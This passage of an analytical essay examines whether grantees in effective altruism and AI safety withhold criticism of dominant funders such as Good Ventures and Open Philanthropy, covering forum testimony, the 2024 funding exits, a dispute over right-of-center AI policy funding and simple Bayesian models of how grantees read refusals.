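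Around the same time, an employee of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, wrote a post about fears he kept hearing from other people. Some feared annoying an important funder by criticizing ideas it supported or questioning its honesty. He had moved to Berkeley the previous year and was surprised each time someone told him they were holding back. In the post, which Longterm Wiki dates to January 2023, he argued that members were harming the community by suppressing valid criticism to keep funders' support.

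His account is useful because he did not share the fear and thought people exaggerated the danger. But it is secondhand, and he did not say how many people he meant or give an example of a lost grant. He advised people to speak up and accept the consequences. He acknowledged that this was easier for him than for others because he was an experienced software engineer who could return to industry if every funder and employer in the field turned against him.

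In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Vox, 2023), Cremer writes that she received a dozen private messages from people who thanked her for speaking up or confessed that they hadn't dared to. One said they had been "too cowardly" to post for fear of getting canceled. Another complained that about ten people controlled nearly all the movement's resources, and that attempting anything those people disagreed with was a waste of time.

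Only one message in this testimony directly alleges retaliation. Its writer had tried to point out problems with the system, and "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". If true, this is what other people were afraid of. But the quoted passage does not identify the funder, the grant or the criticism, or explain how the writer knew why the money was refused, so nobody can tell whether it was punishment or an ordinary refusal.

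Milan Griffes (2023) posted a link to the essay on the forum. The replies were mostly about other parts of it, such as whether anyone could have foreseen the collapse of FTX, but one commenter called the messages upsetting and wished there were a way to remove the fear.

### Fear between peers, and of the public

Members of the field also hesitate to criticize people other than funders. In a 2023 forum post, a researcher who had done some grantmaking discussed which groups in effective altruism feel uncomfortable criticizing which others. He roughly concluded that everyone is at least a little afraid of everyone else. He based this on personal experience, introspection and management books, and did not try to establish how serious the problem was.

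He contrasted charities for the global poor with longtermist organizations. GiveWell's founders were not friends with the people whose charities they evaluated, so they could be blunt. People who might evaluate longtermist groups go to the same conferences as the people who run them, and few evaluations of those groups are public. A philosopher who replied to the post added that disputing the evidence for a health program feels less personal than saying that someone's ideas or management are poor. Although he had criticized the movement repeatedly, he still found criticism stressful and hard to give without annoying people.

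In the earlier model, these are mostly social penalties, which a second funder would not remove. But the post's author thought the fear of funders was particularly strong, because there were few of them, their opinions seemed highly correlated, and upsetting one could feel like a lifetime ban from most senior positions. He knew many funders personally and respected them, but they still made him very nervous.

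Almost nobody in these accounts estimates how likely punishment is. The author came closest when he asked whether an employee should risk a roughly 3% chance of resentment to criticize a manager. If the group in the earlier example that would lose $1.4 million had a 3% chance of losing its grant, its expected loss would be $42,000. The expected loss would be lower if some resentful funders renewed grants anyway.

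He also argued that funders are wary of criticizing grantees in public. Funders are few, they have little time to answer replies, and an attack on somebody weaker looks like bullying, so they rarely say anything bad about an organization and instead just don't fund it. A commenter doubted that awkwardness had much to do with this, arguing that people with power over others can get what they want without public criticism. The author replied that they often can't, since a manager may have to keep working with a team he has complaints about. Whichever of them is right, grantees see very few open disagreements between a funder and an organization it supports.

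### How much weight the testimony can bear

Adding up these accounts could easily count the same people several times. Cremer's correspondents may include some of the ten anonymous authors, and the people who talked to the LessWrong employee may include some from both groups. Many people may also have got the belief from the same source. If a senior scholar tells five students that Open Philanthropy punishes critics, and each student tells a friend, ten people now believe it based on one person's guess. The timing also matters, because most of the accounts from 2023 followed the collapse of FTX, when trust in the movement's leaders was low and criticizing them was fashionable.

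People also have a reason to blame their silence on funders. One commenter on *the number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a forum post about anonymous accounts, noted that fear of professional retaliation earns sympathy, while fear of funny looks seems cowardly. People with either fear will tend to say they fear retaliation. Another commenter thought that much of what people posted anonymously was surprisingly mild, and asked for examples of retaliation. The mildness may mean that the writers had little to fear, or that they were afraid to say even mild things under their own names.

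People who deny the problem also have interests. Funders want a reputation for tolerance, and the commenter who found the scholars' fears unwarranted was about to join the funder in question. He disclosed this, and anybody could check his point about the grant records. The general impression of people who feel free to speak is harder to check. The philosopher who found criticism stressful warned that such people see others speaking up and conclude that everyone feels as free as they do, though those with the most serious disagreements may be saying nothing to them.

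Sincere people can also misread a funder, because from outside they can't tell whether it has considered and rejected an argument or never read it. Michael Plant, who runs a research institute on happiness, wrote under Cremer and Kemp's post that he had raised the measurement of well-being with GiveWell about once a year since 2015, and had come to believe its staff thought him a crank. In the same thread, an Open Philanthropy employee wrote that he had investigated the field in 2015, found the research weak, and read some of Plant's work over the years but disagreed with it. Plant, who first dealt with Open Philanthropy in 2021, told him it would have been really helpful to hear this at the time. Plant's complaint was mainly about GiveWell, so the employee's account did not refute it.

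Everyone else's silence is the hardest thing to interpret. People with the most to lose are the least likely to speak up, even anonymously if their details would identify them, so the number of complaints could greatly understate how many people hold back. Contented grantees have no particular reason to write a forum post either, and the number of complaints doesn't show how many of them there are.

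### Effective altruism and AI safety

Much of this testimony concerns a movement that funds many causes. The award to the Gates Foundation and Plant's dispute were about global health and well-being. Cremer and Kemp wrote about existential risk as a whole, which includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. They worked at university institutes rather than at nonprofits that depend on one donor for most of their budget. The ten anonymous authors are closer to the situation of AI safety grantees, since most of them worked on existential risk and many lived on grants, but they did not say how many worked on AI. No named head of an AI safety group says in these accounts that she withheld a particular criticism of her funder to protect a grant.

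The accounts still bear on AI safety, because the same funder dominated both fields and the same people often worked in them. The witnesses disagree about how AI safety researchers treat criticism. The post on discomfort reports many candid discussions of strategies and research directions. A commenter replied that the community barely engages with critics, and cited a well-qualified researcher's series of posts questioning the idea that AI systems would deceive their trainers, which drew one or two thoughtful comments. That series was neglected rather than withheld. People who expect to be ignored may not bother to write, but their silence would then have nothing to do with fear of a funder.

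A short exchange under Cremer and Kemp's post bears more directly on hidden dissent over AI strategy. Cremer and Kemp had complained in their paper that the field seldom took seriously the option of stopping a dangerous technology, and that proposals to halt AI were scarce. One reader objected that he regularly saw proposals in the community to stop or regulate AI development. Another asked him whether any of them were public.

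## The 2024 withdrawal of funding and its effects

In the testimony from 2021 to 2023, almost nobody could point to money that a funder had taken away. That changed in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said it had expanded too quickly and its leaders wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more "bought in" to. It apologized to the affected grantees, whom it had already told, and wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

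### An announcement without a list

Berger (2024) shared the news in *An update from Good Ventures*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on June 14. He called the reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes, which includes AI safety. Open Philanthropy's staff would now need a stronger case before recommending any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited time and attention. One commenter predicted that the staff would expect a huge shift and feel unable to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and called "huge" a matter of judgment.

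Berger named only one area, research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to start funding this research, so Good Ventures was refusing to enter the area rather than leaving it.

Readers pieced together the rest. One listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, added "rationality community building". The rationality community is a loose network of people, many of them on LessWrong, who try to improve their reasoning and took up AI risk early. In November Toby Tremlett (2024) asked grantees to share information in a forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list by then.

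Moskovitz withheld details because, he wrote, people use additional information as additional "attack surface". He explained that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who were debating the borders of the decision with him in the comments and in private messages. Some readers had thought he meant hostile journalists. His reluctance is understandable, but a list of the areas losing funding would have shown other donors where the gaps were and reassured grantees whose work was not on it.

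### Leaving a topic or refusing an organization

Good Ventures described the change as a withdrawal from certain topics. Habryka believed it went further, and said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him that the policy was more like a blacklist. By his account, an organization that did any work in a dropped area could not really get a grant, though there might be occasional exceptions if that work was a small fraction of what it did.

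Moskovitz neither spelled out the rule nor rejected Habryka's description of it. He wrote that Good Ventures had first tried a more targeted approach, but he couldn't predict from his impressions at the time of a grant whether he would later regret it, so he had resorted to "broad strokes". Habryka thanked him for clarifying that the policy was closer to a blacklist than the announcement had suggested.

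Some evidence suggests that Good Ventures did not apply such a rule everywhere. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works on animals, global health and AI, continued to study insects and digital minds after the exits. It told Tremlett that it had lost support for those subjects and mentioned no wider loss. The policy may have been stricter for the rationality community, where Moskovitz objected to the community itself as well as to particular projects.

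The difference matters a great deal to a dependent grantee. Suppose the group in the earlier model, which gets $1.4 million a year from its main funder, wants to run a $100,000 project on digital minds, and another donor offers to pay for it. If the main funder has only stopped funding the topic, the group can accept without risking its main grant. If the main funder refuses to fund any organization that works on the topic, accepting puts the $1.4 million at risk. If the chance of losing that money is 5%, the expected loss is $70,000, or 70% of the project's cost.

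A second donor normally makes a group less dependent on the first, but here accepting the second donor's money puts the first donor's funding at risk. The wider rule also gives colleagues a reason to interfere with each other's work. Someone who works on an approved subject could lose their job over a colleague's side project, so they might press for the project to stop or at least stay off the website. If nobody knows exactly what the rule covers, a careful director might also worry about a blog post or a conference invitation.

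Digital minds research is an example of how such a rule can restrict disagreement about AI strategy. Habryka argued that people study the subject because of how they expect AI to develop, and that AI risk is too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions people may reach. Another commenter suggested that the research could help with safety, because developers who understood what an AI system wanted might be able to pay it to reveal that its goals conflicted with theirs. A skeptic replied that the system would suspect a trick. Whoever is right, a safety group that found the idea promising would have to choose between pursuing it and protecting its main grant.

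Moskovitz answered that he wanted control over his own grants. He wrote that if the rationality community wanted to decide for itself how to spend money, it should find funders who sincerely shared its approach. He expected both sides to be better off. That is a reasonable position for a donor, but it doesn't help grantees much until they find such a funder.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered questions at length under Berger's post. He later deleted his account, and the forum now shows his comments without his name. However, a saved copy of his profile preserves many of them, and other commenters quoted several more under his name.

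One reason Moskovitz gave was his limited attention. He wrote that he spent some energy on nearly every cause, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time, for example, without being persuaded that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but there were more and more such areas, and he preferred that someone who felt strongly about them take over. He said he had long deferred to others, until it became too much.

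Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did. He couldn't know them all, and he had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust the community, or even Open Philanthropy's judgment, by default. In 2019, for example, his side made a grant to a group that later, in unrelated work, supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Local people blamed Moskovitz for backing Boudin, although he hadn't voted for him, and a public clarification helped only a little.

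The rationality community troubled him more directly. He objected to its habit of "decoupling", which means judging an idea separately from its social implications or its holder's other opinions. He thought this made room for people with fringe opinions as long as they held one true contrarian view. He wrote that he no longer wanted to wake up and find that someone he loathed had been given a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". Habryka replied that declining to dismiss somebody on every subject is very different from welcoming them into the community, and that the community is highly selective about whom it respects.

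In 2024, a presidential election year, Moskovitz was also anxious about retribution for the couple's national political work. He gave this as an example of a burden he accepted because he believed in the work. It was therefore not a reason to stop funding work on shrimp or digital minds in particular, but it used up energy he might otherwise have spent defending that funding.

Many readers described all this as public relations, and Moskovitz objected. The confusion began when Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about grants that could hurt their public reputation, or that were "weird" in a way that might burden them further. Moskovitz called this basically right and added that the whole movement bore such burdens. He later withdrew the comment, explaining that he had taken the second half of Habryka's sentence to cover burdens other than harm to reputation. He listed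 energy, attention, stress and political influence, all of which he considered more limited than money. After several more exchanges, he asked people to quote rather than paraphrase him.

Moskovitz was right that reputation alone does not explain the cuts. One commenter pointed out that most of the past year's bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures kept, much of it about work on the risk of human extinction from AI. But reputation was clearly one reason. Moskovitz told the same commenter that there would still be plenty of negative attention and that he came from the "less is less" school of PR. He described the cuts most precisely when he said they fell where "low conviction" overlapped with the "highest pain potential".

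By that standard, a group can be quite controversial and keep its grant if the donor strongly believes in its work. A group that disputes the donor's strategy has less protection. Suppose two AI policy groups each attract a hostile newspaper article, and the donor agrees with the first group but doubts the second. He will more easily tolerate the article about the first. The second group's opinions have made its position less secure, even though nobody has punished it for them.

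### Who lost money and who replaced it

When Good Ventures stopped funding an area, a grantee could lose a very large share of its budget even if the amount was small for Good Ventures. Most of the organizations that publicly described their losses worked on animal welfare, and most of their replacement money came from the Navigation Fund, a foundation then in its first year of grantmaking.

| Recipient | What it lost | Replacement reported in late 2024 |
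|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Support for work on farmed invertebrates and, by its own speculative estimate, significant funding for work on digital minds | Navigation Fund for insect work through 2026; some money for digital minds, with no long-term commitment |
| Wild Animal Initiative | About half its budget, once its grant ended in June 2026 | About $1 million planned for the second half of 2026 |
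| New York University's wild animal program | Support after August 2025 | About $200,000 a year for a year and a half |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80–90% of its funding, after 2025 | Navigation Fund through 2026 |
| Scientists studying insect sentience | Open Philanthropy grants | Partial, through the new Arthropoda Foundation |

Good Ventures gave at least some of these groups a long time to adjust. Wild Animal Initiative's Open Philanthropy grant of $2 million a year ran for two years after the announcement. Even so, the group almost immediately cut its planned 2025 budget for grants to outside researchers from $2 million to $670,000, because it wasn't sure it could sustain the program.

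Cameron Meyer Shorb, the director of Wild Animal Initiative, wrote in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* that the extra $1 million in replacement funding would last three months at the group's current spending, or five months if it cut its budget by 40%. The Navigation Fund had made a non-binding promise and planned to decide in late 2026 whether to continue. Meyer Shorb wanted to cover the whole budget without either funder by the end of 2027, and he was looking for many small donors so that the group would not depend on one large donor again.

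Accounts of Rethink Priorities' losses differ somewhat. The organization wrote that Good Ventures' funding for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of its work over the previous eighteen months, but Meyer Shorb reported that its wild animal program had not been receiving Open Philanthropy money for that purpose. Most of the animal-related loss was therefore probably in shrimp and insect research. For 2025, Rethink Priorities asked for $920,000 for animal welfare and named the withdrawal of funding for farmed invertebrates as one of its difficulties. The work continued, though, and the 2026 plans from Marcus A. Davis, one of the organization's founders, still included digital minds and farmed insects.

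The losses on the rationality side are harder to establish. Habryka reported that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund Lightcone. A member of a related group of projects (the prediction market Manifold, the funding platform Manifund and the conference Manifest) wrote in Tremlett's thread that Open Philanthropy had never funded them, which means they had no grants to lose. He speculated that the conference's choice of speakers had made them too great a reputational risk. In the same thread, the director of Leaf, an organization that works with high-school students, blamed its shortage of money partly on an Open Philanthropy policy against community-building grants aimed at minors. Leaf had found no replacement, though its director also worked part-time at another effective altruist fund that was willing to make such grants. Nobody who answered Tremlett reported a new funder for the rationality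 programs.

Good Ventures had hoped that other donors would step in and that the affected fields would eventually become more resilient. One donor quickly stepped in to fund animal work, although wild animals had not been a priority for it before. Habryka doubted that the exits would generally attract donors. He argued that unusual work on subjects such as wild animals and the far future had attracted several of the other large funders, including Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz found this hard to believe and thought the movement had become less appealing to funders as it took on more such work. There is little evidence so far to settle the disagreement. The Navigation Fund's example is consistent with both views, because it funded unusual causes but only after Good Ventures had left.

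Berger and an anonymous commenter also gave different accounts of whether Open Philanthropy's staff could look for replacement money. Berger said Open Philanthropy was open to funding the dropped areas if another donor wanted to pay, and noted that his post had invited such donors to get in touch. The commenter had heard that Open Philanthropy told staff it was no longer doing certain work, rather than that they needed to find someone else to pay for it, and that some of its leaders also wanted to drop the areas. The commenter would not name sources, to avoid revealing who was behind the account. After Berger's reply, the commenter accepted that Open Philanthropy was more open to other donors than it had seemed.

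### The partial reopening

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy added an update under Berger's 2024 post, saying that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds, the area Berger had named. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of proposals in a few other areas, including right-of-center AI policy and research on the long-run future, but would judge these case by case. Open Philanthropy hoped to develop clearer rules over time. It didn't regard the change as very large, because by then it was directing more money from other donors, who could fund promising work that Good Ventures wouldn't.

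The update came less than sixteen months after the exits. It did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationality community. In November 2025 Wild Animal Initiative was still telling supporters that Open Philanthropy no longer funded wild animal welfare.

Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the reversal on digital minds. Public criticism did not prevent it and may have contributed, since several commenters on Berger's post had argued that the field should not ignore the question. Interest in whether AI systems have experiences had also grown, and Good Ventures may have had more time.

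Grantees would still have had trouble using the update to plan their next project. Although they knew they could ask for funding to work on digital minds, in the case-by-case areas they knew only that refusal was no longer automatic. A group that had read Habryka's account might still have wondered whether asking about one of those areas would affect its other grants.

### Whether the exits silenced anyone

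Nothing in the public record suggests that Good Ventures stopped funding work on wild animals, shrimp or digital minds because the people doing it had criticized Good Ventures. It explicitly declined to fault their work, and Moskovitz's comments on insect welfare describe an ordinary disagreement about priorities.

The rationality community is a less clear case. Moskovitz objected to opinions that the community tolerated, so speech played a part in the decision. But the speech he described was not criticism of him, his strategy or an AI company, and his comments about decoupling and platforms don't show that he dropped the wider community for criticizing him. Lightcone's case is harder to classify because its leader had been a persistent critic of Open Philanthropy.

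Good Ventures could still have caused a chilling effect without retaliating, and Moskovitz seemed to concede that it had. He wrote to Habryka that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and added that he hadn't been aiming for this and would try to mitigate it. Habryka said he might send examples when he noticed them, if doing so didn't make matters worse.

This admission from the field's largest donor is weaker evidence than it looks. Moskovitz had just been talking about Open Philanthropy's staff, and he based the remark on Habryka's reading of "their feelings and beliefs", which he trusted more than his own because he didn't work in the office. He was accepting a critic's impression of the staff, not reporting anything he had seen among grantees. Habryka also used the term broadly. Elsewhere in the discussion he worried about a chilling effect on people trying to think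 carefully about difficult subjects, which covers much more than withheld criticism of a funder.

The best sign that a grantee actually kept quiet about the exits is secondhand. The Navigation Fund did not publish a list of the animal groups it gave replacement funding, and Meyer Shorb understood that this was because at least one of them thought being named would be a PR risk. That charity was hiding a fact about its funding rather than a criticism.

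Four other groups (Rethink Priorities, Wild Animal Initiative, Leaf and the Shrimp Welfare Project) described their losses openly, under their own names. Their answers were restrained. Tremlett added a postscript saying his question was not "a rhetorical dig" at Good Ventures, and he also praised Good Ventures for what it had made possible. Gratitude could explain this tone as well as fear could, and so could Tremlett's main aim of helping grantees and donors find each other.

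Habryka, the harshest critic in the discussion, told Moskovitz publicly that he thought the combined grants of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy were bad for the world. Moskovitz replied politely and at length. At one point he wrote that speaking up had been a mistake, but he then took that back and apologized for getting frustrated. Grantees who followed the exchange could see that Moskovitz would listen to severe criticism but found it exhausting.

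Moskovitz's exhaustion matters because Good Ventures gave a shortage of time and energy as its reason for the exits. Open Philanthropy's staff would set a higher bar for grants that used up a lot of either. Public criticism from a grantee uses up both, since somebody has to read it and decide whether to answer. Moskovitz also wanted fewer attacks from effective altruists, among other things. A donor who tries to avoid grants that take a lot of time and energy could therefore end up avoiding critics without deciding to punish them. Nobody has shown that Good Ventures did this, but a grantee could reasonably worry about it after reading the announcement.

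The exits gave grantees more reason to believe that they could lose funding over an awkward subject or association. They gave only indirect reason to raise p, which in the earlier model is the risk grantees believe they run by criticizing the funder. Some grantees may have raised it anyway, because they had no list of the dropped areas and could not tell how much conviction, embarrassment and annoyance had each influenced the decisions.

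Any added caution about criticizing funders would mostly affect groups that kept their funding. Wild Animal Initiative was already planning for a future without Open Philanthropy, so it had less to lose by criticizing the decision. An AI safety group due for renewal the following spring still had funding to lose, and it had just seen that a funder could drop work for reasons unrelated to the work's quality.

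## Unwritten funder preferences and how grantees guess them

The 2024 exits left some grantees unsure which subjects could lose them their funding. An ordinary refusal creates the same uncertainty on a smaller scale. The rejected applicant tries to work out why from the wording of an email, a program officer's tone and whatever friends have heard. These guesses can lead a group to avoid a subject or a criticism that no funder asked it to avoid.

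### What a refusal reveals

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, ran out of money in 2025, and its head published funders' rejections. The Long-Term Future Fund had sent a standard letter saying it had too many applications to give feedback. Longview praised the group's work but said there were more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. Open Philanthropy, which gave the fullest answer, doubted the group's "political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record too weak, given how scarce donations were for that type of organization.

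Even after this, the group's head wondered how Open Philanthropy had judged political aptitude and how far short the group had fallen. He wrote that he might have turned down the work or changed the group's plans if he had known in 2023 what results funders expected. He blamed informal methods and a bias toward research, not punishment.

An applicant who has publicly criticized the funder has one more explanation to consider. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the funder punishes critics. If it doesn't, her application has a 70% chance of refusal, because most applications fail. If it does, the chance is 95%. After one refusal, by Bayes' rule, her credence that the funder punishes critics should be

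(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.19 / 0.75, or about 25%

The refusal barely changes her mind, because she would probably have been refused anyway. She would need five refusals in a row to raise her credence above 50%, and they would have to be independent, which they wouldn't be if she kept submitting the same weak proposal.

A rumor can raise her credence much more. Suppose a friend tells her about a critic who lost a grant, and she thinks she is four times as likely to hear such a story about a funder that punishes critics as about one that doesn't. Together with the refusal, the story raises her credence to 58%. If she hears it from three people and doesn't realize that they all got it from the same source, she will be almost certain that the funder punishes critics.

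These beliefs are inputs to the earlier model of the decision to speak. In this example, punishment adds 25 percentage points to the chance of refusal, so the risk from criticizing is her credence multiplied by 25%. The last column applies that risk to the group that would lose $1.4 million.

| What she has learned | Credence that the funder punishes critics | Added risk from criticizing | Expected loss |
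|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 5% | $70,000 |
| One refusal | 25% | 6% | $89,000 |
| One refusal and one story | 58% | 14% | $202,000 |
| One refusal and the same story three times, counted as three stories | 96% | 24% | $335,000 |

How much weight a story of punishment deserves depends on how often people tell such stories about funders that never punish anyone. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser (2024) wrote that most of the guesses he had come across about Open Philanthropy's refusals were wrong. If he is right, stories of punishment will circulate whatever the funder does. Suppose the applicant had a 60% chance of hearing such a story if the funder doesn't punish people and a 90% chance if it does. Hearing one should then raise her credence that the funder punishes people only from 25% to 33%, but few people ask the friend who tells them a story how the friend knows it.

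If renewals usually succeed, a refused renewal is stronger evidence of retaliation than a refused first application. For example, a grantee who has criticized her funder might think there is a 20% chance that it punishes critics. If funders that punish critics refuse 60% of their renewals and other funders refuse 10%, a single refusal should raise her estimate to 60%, even if she has heard no rumors. A funder that rarely drops grantees therefore has more reason to explain itself when it does.

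### Hints and the cost of guessing wrong

Program officers also hint at funders' preferences, sometimes without meaning to. An officer who advises an applicant not to lead with a particular project may be passing on a donor's restriction, giving a personal opinion or trying to save everyone time. The applicant has no good way to tell which, and asking would be awkward.

Habryka thought Open Philanthropy mostly conveyed its preferences to grantees through hints. He believed it would never ask them outright to avoid controversy, because the request itself could cause a scandal, and that grantees who missed the hints would get less and less money. Several organizations had told him that Open Philanthropy had strongly hinted they might lose everything if they started work in certain areas. He did not name the organizations, so nobody else can check what Open Philanthropy's officers said or meant.

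A funder's staff may also guess what their donor wants. Habryka expected Open Philanthropy's estimates of a grant's value to be less accurate where Good Ventures had strong opinions about reputation, because staff need a good relationship with their main donor and repeated disagreement strains it. If so, a grant officer might drop a proposal that the donor would have accepted. Applicants would then be adjusting to the officer's guess about the donor.

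Grantees have good reason to be cautious. Suppose the group with $1.4 million at stake is considering a project to brief conservative legislators, which it values at $140,000. If it wrongly assumes that the funder objects, it loses only the project, but the opposite mistake would lose it the $1.4 million. It should therefore drop the project if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the funder would cut it off. At 15%, dropping the project would be sensible even though the funder most likely has no objection.

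### The dispute over right-of-center policy work

The example resembles a real argument from the autumn of 2024. Habryka wrote that, as far as he could tell from what he had heard, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz's activity in the Democratic Party. He feared that AI policy groups would avoid conservatives to protect their funding, which would make AI a more partisan issue. He labeled his comment speculation, though he was quite confident of the broad trends.

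Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, reposted the claim on November 6 in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The next day Zachary Robinson, who led another organization, quoted the sentence about right-of-center work and replied "This is false," without giving evidence. Habryka objected that a bare contradiction left nothing to discuss, and said several people at or close to Open Philanthropy had agreed with him that the funder was very hesitant about such work.

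Six readers marked Robinson's reply as helpful. In February 2026 Richard Ngo called this odd because, in his view, the reply offered only an authority figure's reassurance. Austin, one of the six, said he meant to thank Robinson for engaging at all, because leaders find it hard to comment in detail.

A week after the denial, Muehlhauser published a long list of corrections to what people believed about Open Philanthropy. He called AI policy work that engages conservatives "especially urgent and neglected" and wrote that his team regularly recommended it to "several funders". A commenter named Jason noticed that the sentence didn't mention Good Ventures and asked whether readers should infer anything from that.

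On November 19 Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team some time earlier that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He described the boundaries as somewhat fuzzy, liable to shift, and pretty far from what Habryka had claimed. Another commenter, David Mathers, asked which kinds he meant and got no answer in the thread.

Habryka was therefore right that a limit existed but, by Muehlhauser's account, wrong about its extent. Muehlhauser's admission is good evidence that the limit existed, since he had no obvious reason to invent an awkward fact about his main donor. His description of its extent is harder to check without knowing what the limit covered. Robinson's denial may have been accurate as a reply to the words "even slightly", but anyone who took it to mean that conservative work faced no special obstacle was mistaken. Habryka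 thought most readers of Muehlhauser's original post would have made the same mistake.

Some of the disagreement was about the meaning of "right-of-center", which can describe a group that conservatives run or a neutral group that talks to them. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work, such as the Horizon fellowship, which places people in the offices of both parties. Muehlhauser cited Horizon as an example of Good Ventures money paying for contact with Republicans. Habryka predicted that Horizon would risk losing its funding if it became publicly associated with the right, but not with the left. Neither man could point to a case that tested this prediction.

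They also disagreed about whether the limit mattered. Muehlhauser argued that it should hardly affect anyone's plans, because other donors had millions, perhaps tens of millions, of dollars available and his team had found few promising right-of-center projects in years of looking. He urged people to start such projects and apply. Habryka replied that the team rarely met the people who could do this work, partly because of Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' choices.

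The funder's search may have turned up few good proposals for either of two reasons. Few conservatives may have wanted to work on AI risk, or potential founders may have heard that nobody would fund them and done something else. The funder can't tell which by counting applications. It would have to find people who considered applying and ask why they didn't.

How much the limit matters also depends on how much of the money came from Good Ventures. Habryka estimated that it supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly of his own AI policy team, and Habryka conceded that the share there might be substantially lower. Berger's figures for 2024 imply a share of roughly 85% across all causes, although Habryka wanted to exclude grants that the other donors would have made anyway. Other donors could clearly save some projects,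 but a founder choosing a career would still want to know that the largest donor might not fund her.

### Checking the claim with a language model

Habryka tried to test his claim by giving a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants to o1-preview, an OpenAI language model. He asked whether any of them might have gone to a right-of-center political think tank or organization in the United States. The model found none. Jeff Kaufman, another forum user, suggested asking the same question about the left, since the model might not be classifying any of the grants as political. This time it picked out 11 of 151 grants, worth about $6.4 million, or 4% of the money.

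The exercise could settle little. The 11 included grants to two housing groups that want more construction, an association of plant-based food companies, and efforts to increase Japanese and Korean foreign aid. Kaufman pointed out that the housing movement is neither clearly left nor clearly right, and that the model seemed to classify global health and animal welfare as inherently left-wing. None of the 11 was a grant for AI policy, the subject of the dispute. Habryka agreed that the answer wasn't great and suggested looking more closely at the AI grants.

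The main problem is that a list of grants leaves out the refusals, which a better classifier would not have solved. If a funder with no political preference made 20 AI policy grants in a year, and 5% of the good proposals came from the right, there would be a 36% chance that none of the grants went to a right-of-center group. The list also covered less than a year, and Open Philanthropy said it was sending this work to other donors, whom the public database mostly omits.

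People who looked for counterexamples by hand did only a little better. One found a grant to a conservative-leaning think tank in Norway, but Habryka dismissed it because he was talking about American politics. Another recalled that in 2021 Open Philanthropy had supported a criminal justice program at the American Conservative Union, which organizes the conservative conference CPAC. That was clearly right-of-center work in the United States, but it predated the changes Habryka was describing and had nothing to do with AI.

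Good Ventures' partial reopening in October 2025 relaxed the limit without making it much easier to predict.

### Why funders explain so little

Muehlhauser's claim that most guesses are wrong is plausible. He wrote that his team often turns down work it considers good because another funder would suit it better or because the team has other priorities that quarter. Habryka, for example, guessed with considerable uncertainty that Redwood Research could not get money from Open Philanthropy if it tried, but Redwood now has a $36 million grant from that funder, which has been renamed.

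Manifund's explanation for its lack of funding is harder to assess. Austin thought that Manifund, the prediction market Manifold and the conference Manifest were at first too "illegible", or hard for outsiders to evaluate. By the time they were better established, Open Philanthropy had hired a full-time grantmaker for forecasting. He speculated that Open Philanthropy then saw them as a reputational risk because of some of Manifest's speakers.

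The second half of this guess fits Moskovitz's stated dislike of giving a platform to people he loathed. But Austin did not describe an application or a refusal, and a forecasting specialist could have preferred other projects for other reasons. If Austin is wrong, a conference organizer who hears his theory may drop a speaker unnecessarily.

Open Philanthropy could correct a guess like this, but doing so can invite more disputes. When people asked why Good Ventures had not explained the 2024 exits more thoroughly on the forum, Moskovitz answered, "Because we've communicated on the forum before". Each explanation had given people something new to dispute, so he preferred to give fewer. Funders' rejections of the Center for AI Policy partly support his view. Open Philanthropy gave the group more reasons than the other funders did, and the group's head published the funder's email and went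 through it line by line. Giving vaguer reasons did not protect the other funders from his criticism, though.

Explanations also take time. A funder that rejects 1,000 applications a year and spends two hours explaining each decision would spend 2,000 hours on explanations, about one full-time job. If a quarter of the applicants argue and each argument takes another four hours, the total rises to 3,000 hours. Grantmakers already have more proposals than they can evaluate promptly, and explanations would take time away from that work.

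Sometimes a funder's staff may not be free to give the real reason for a rejection. Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy could say little about what it wouldn't fund because a frank statement might make people annoyed with Moskovitz. An officer who tells a conservative group that the donor doesn't want to support it gives the group a damaging story about the donor. Saying that the other applicants were strong is safer, and often true.

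### Cheaper disclosures

A list of what a donor won't fund is probably the most useful thing to publish. Jason did not object to Good Ventures avoiding work that conflicted with its values, but he argued that a funder so important to a field should be fairly open about such limits so that other people could adjust. For example, someone who cares about an excluded area might decide to earn money and donate to it instead of working in it. One page would inform every applicant, and the funder wouldn't have to discuss any particular group.

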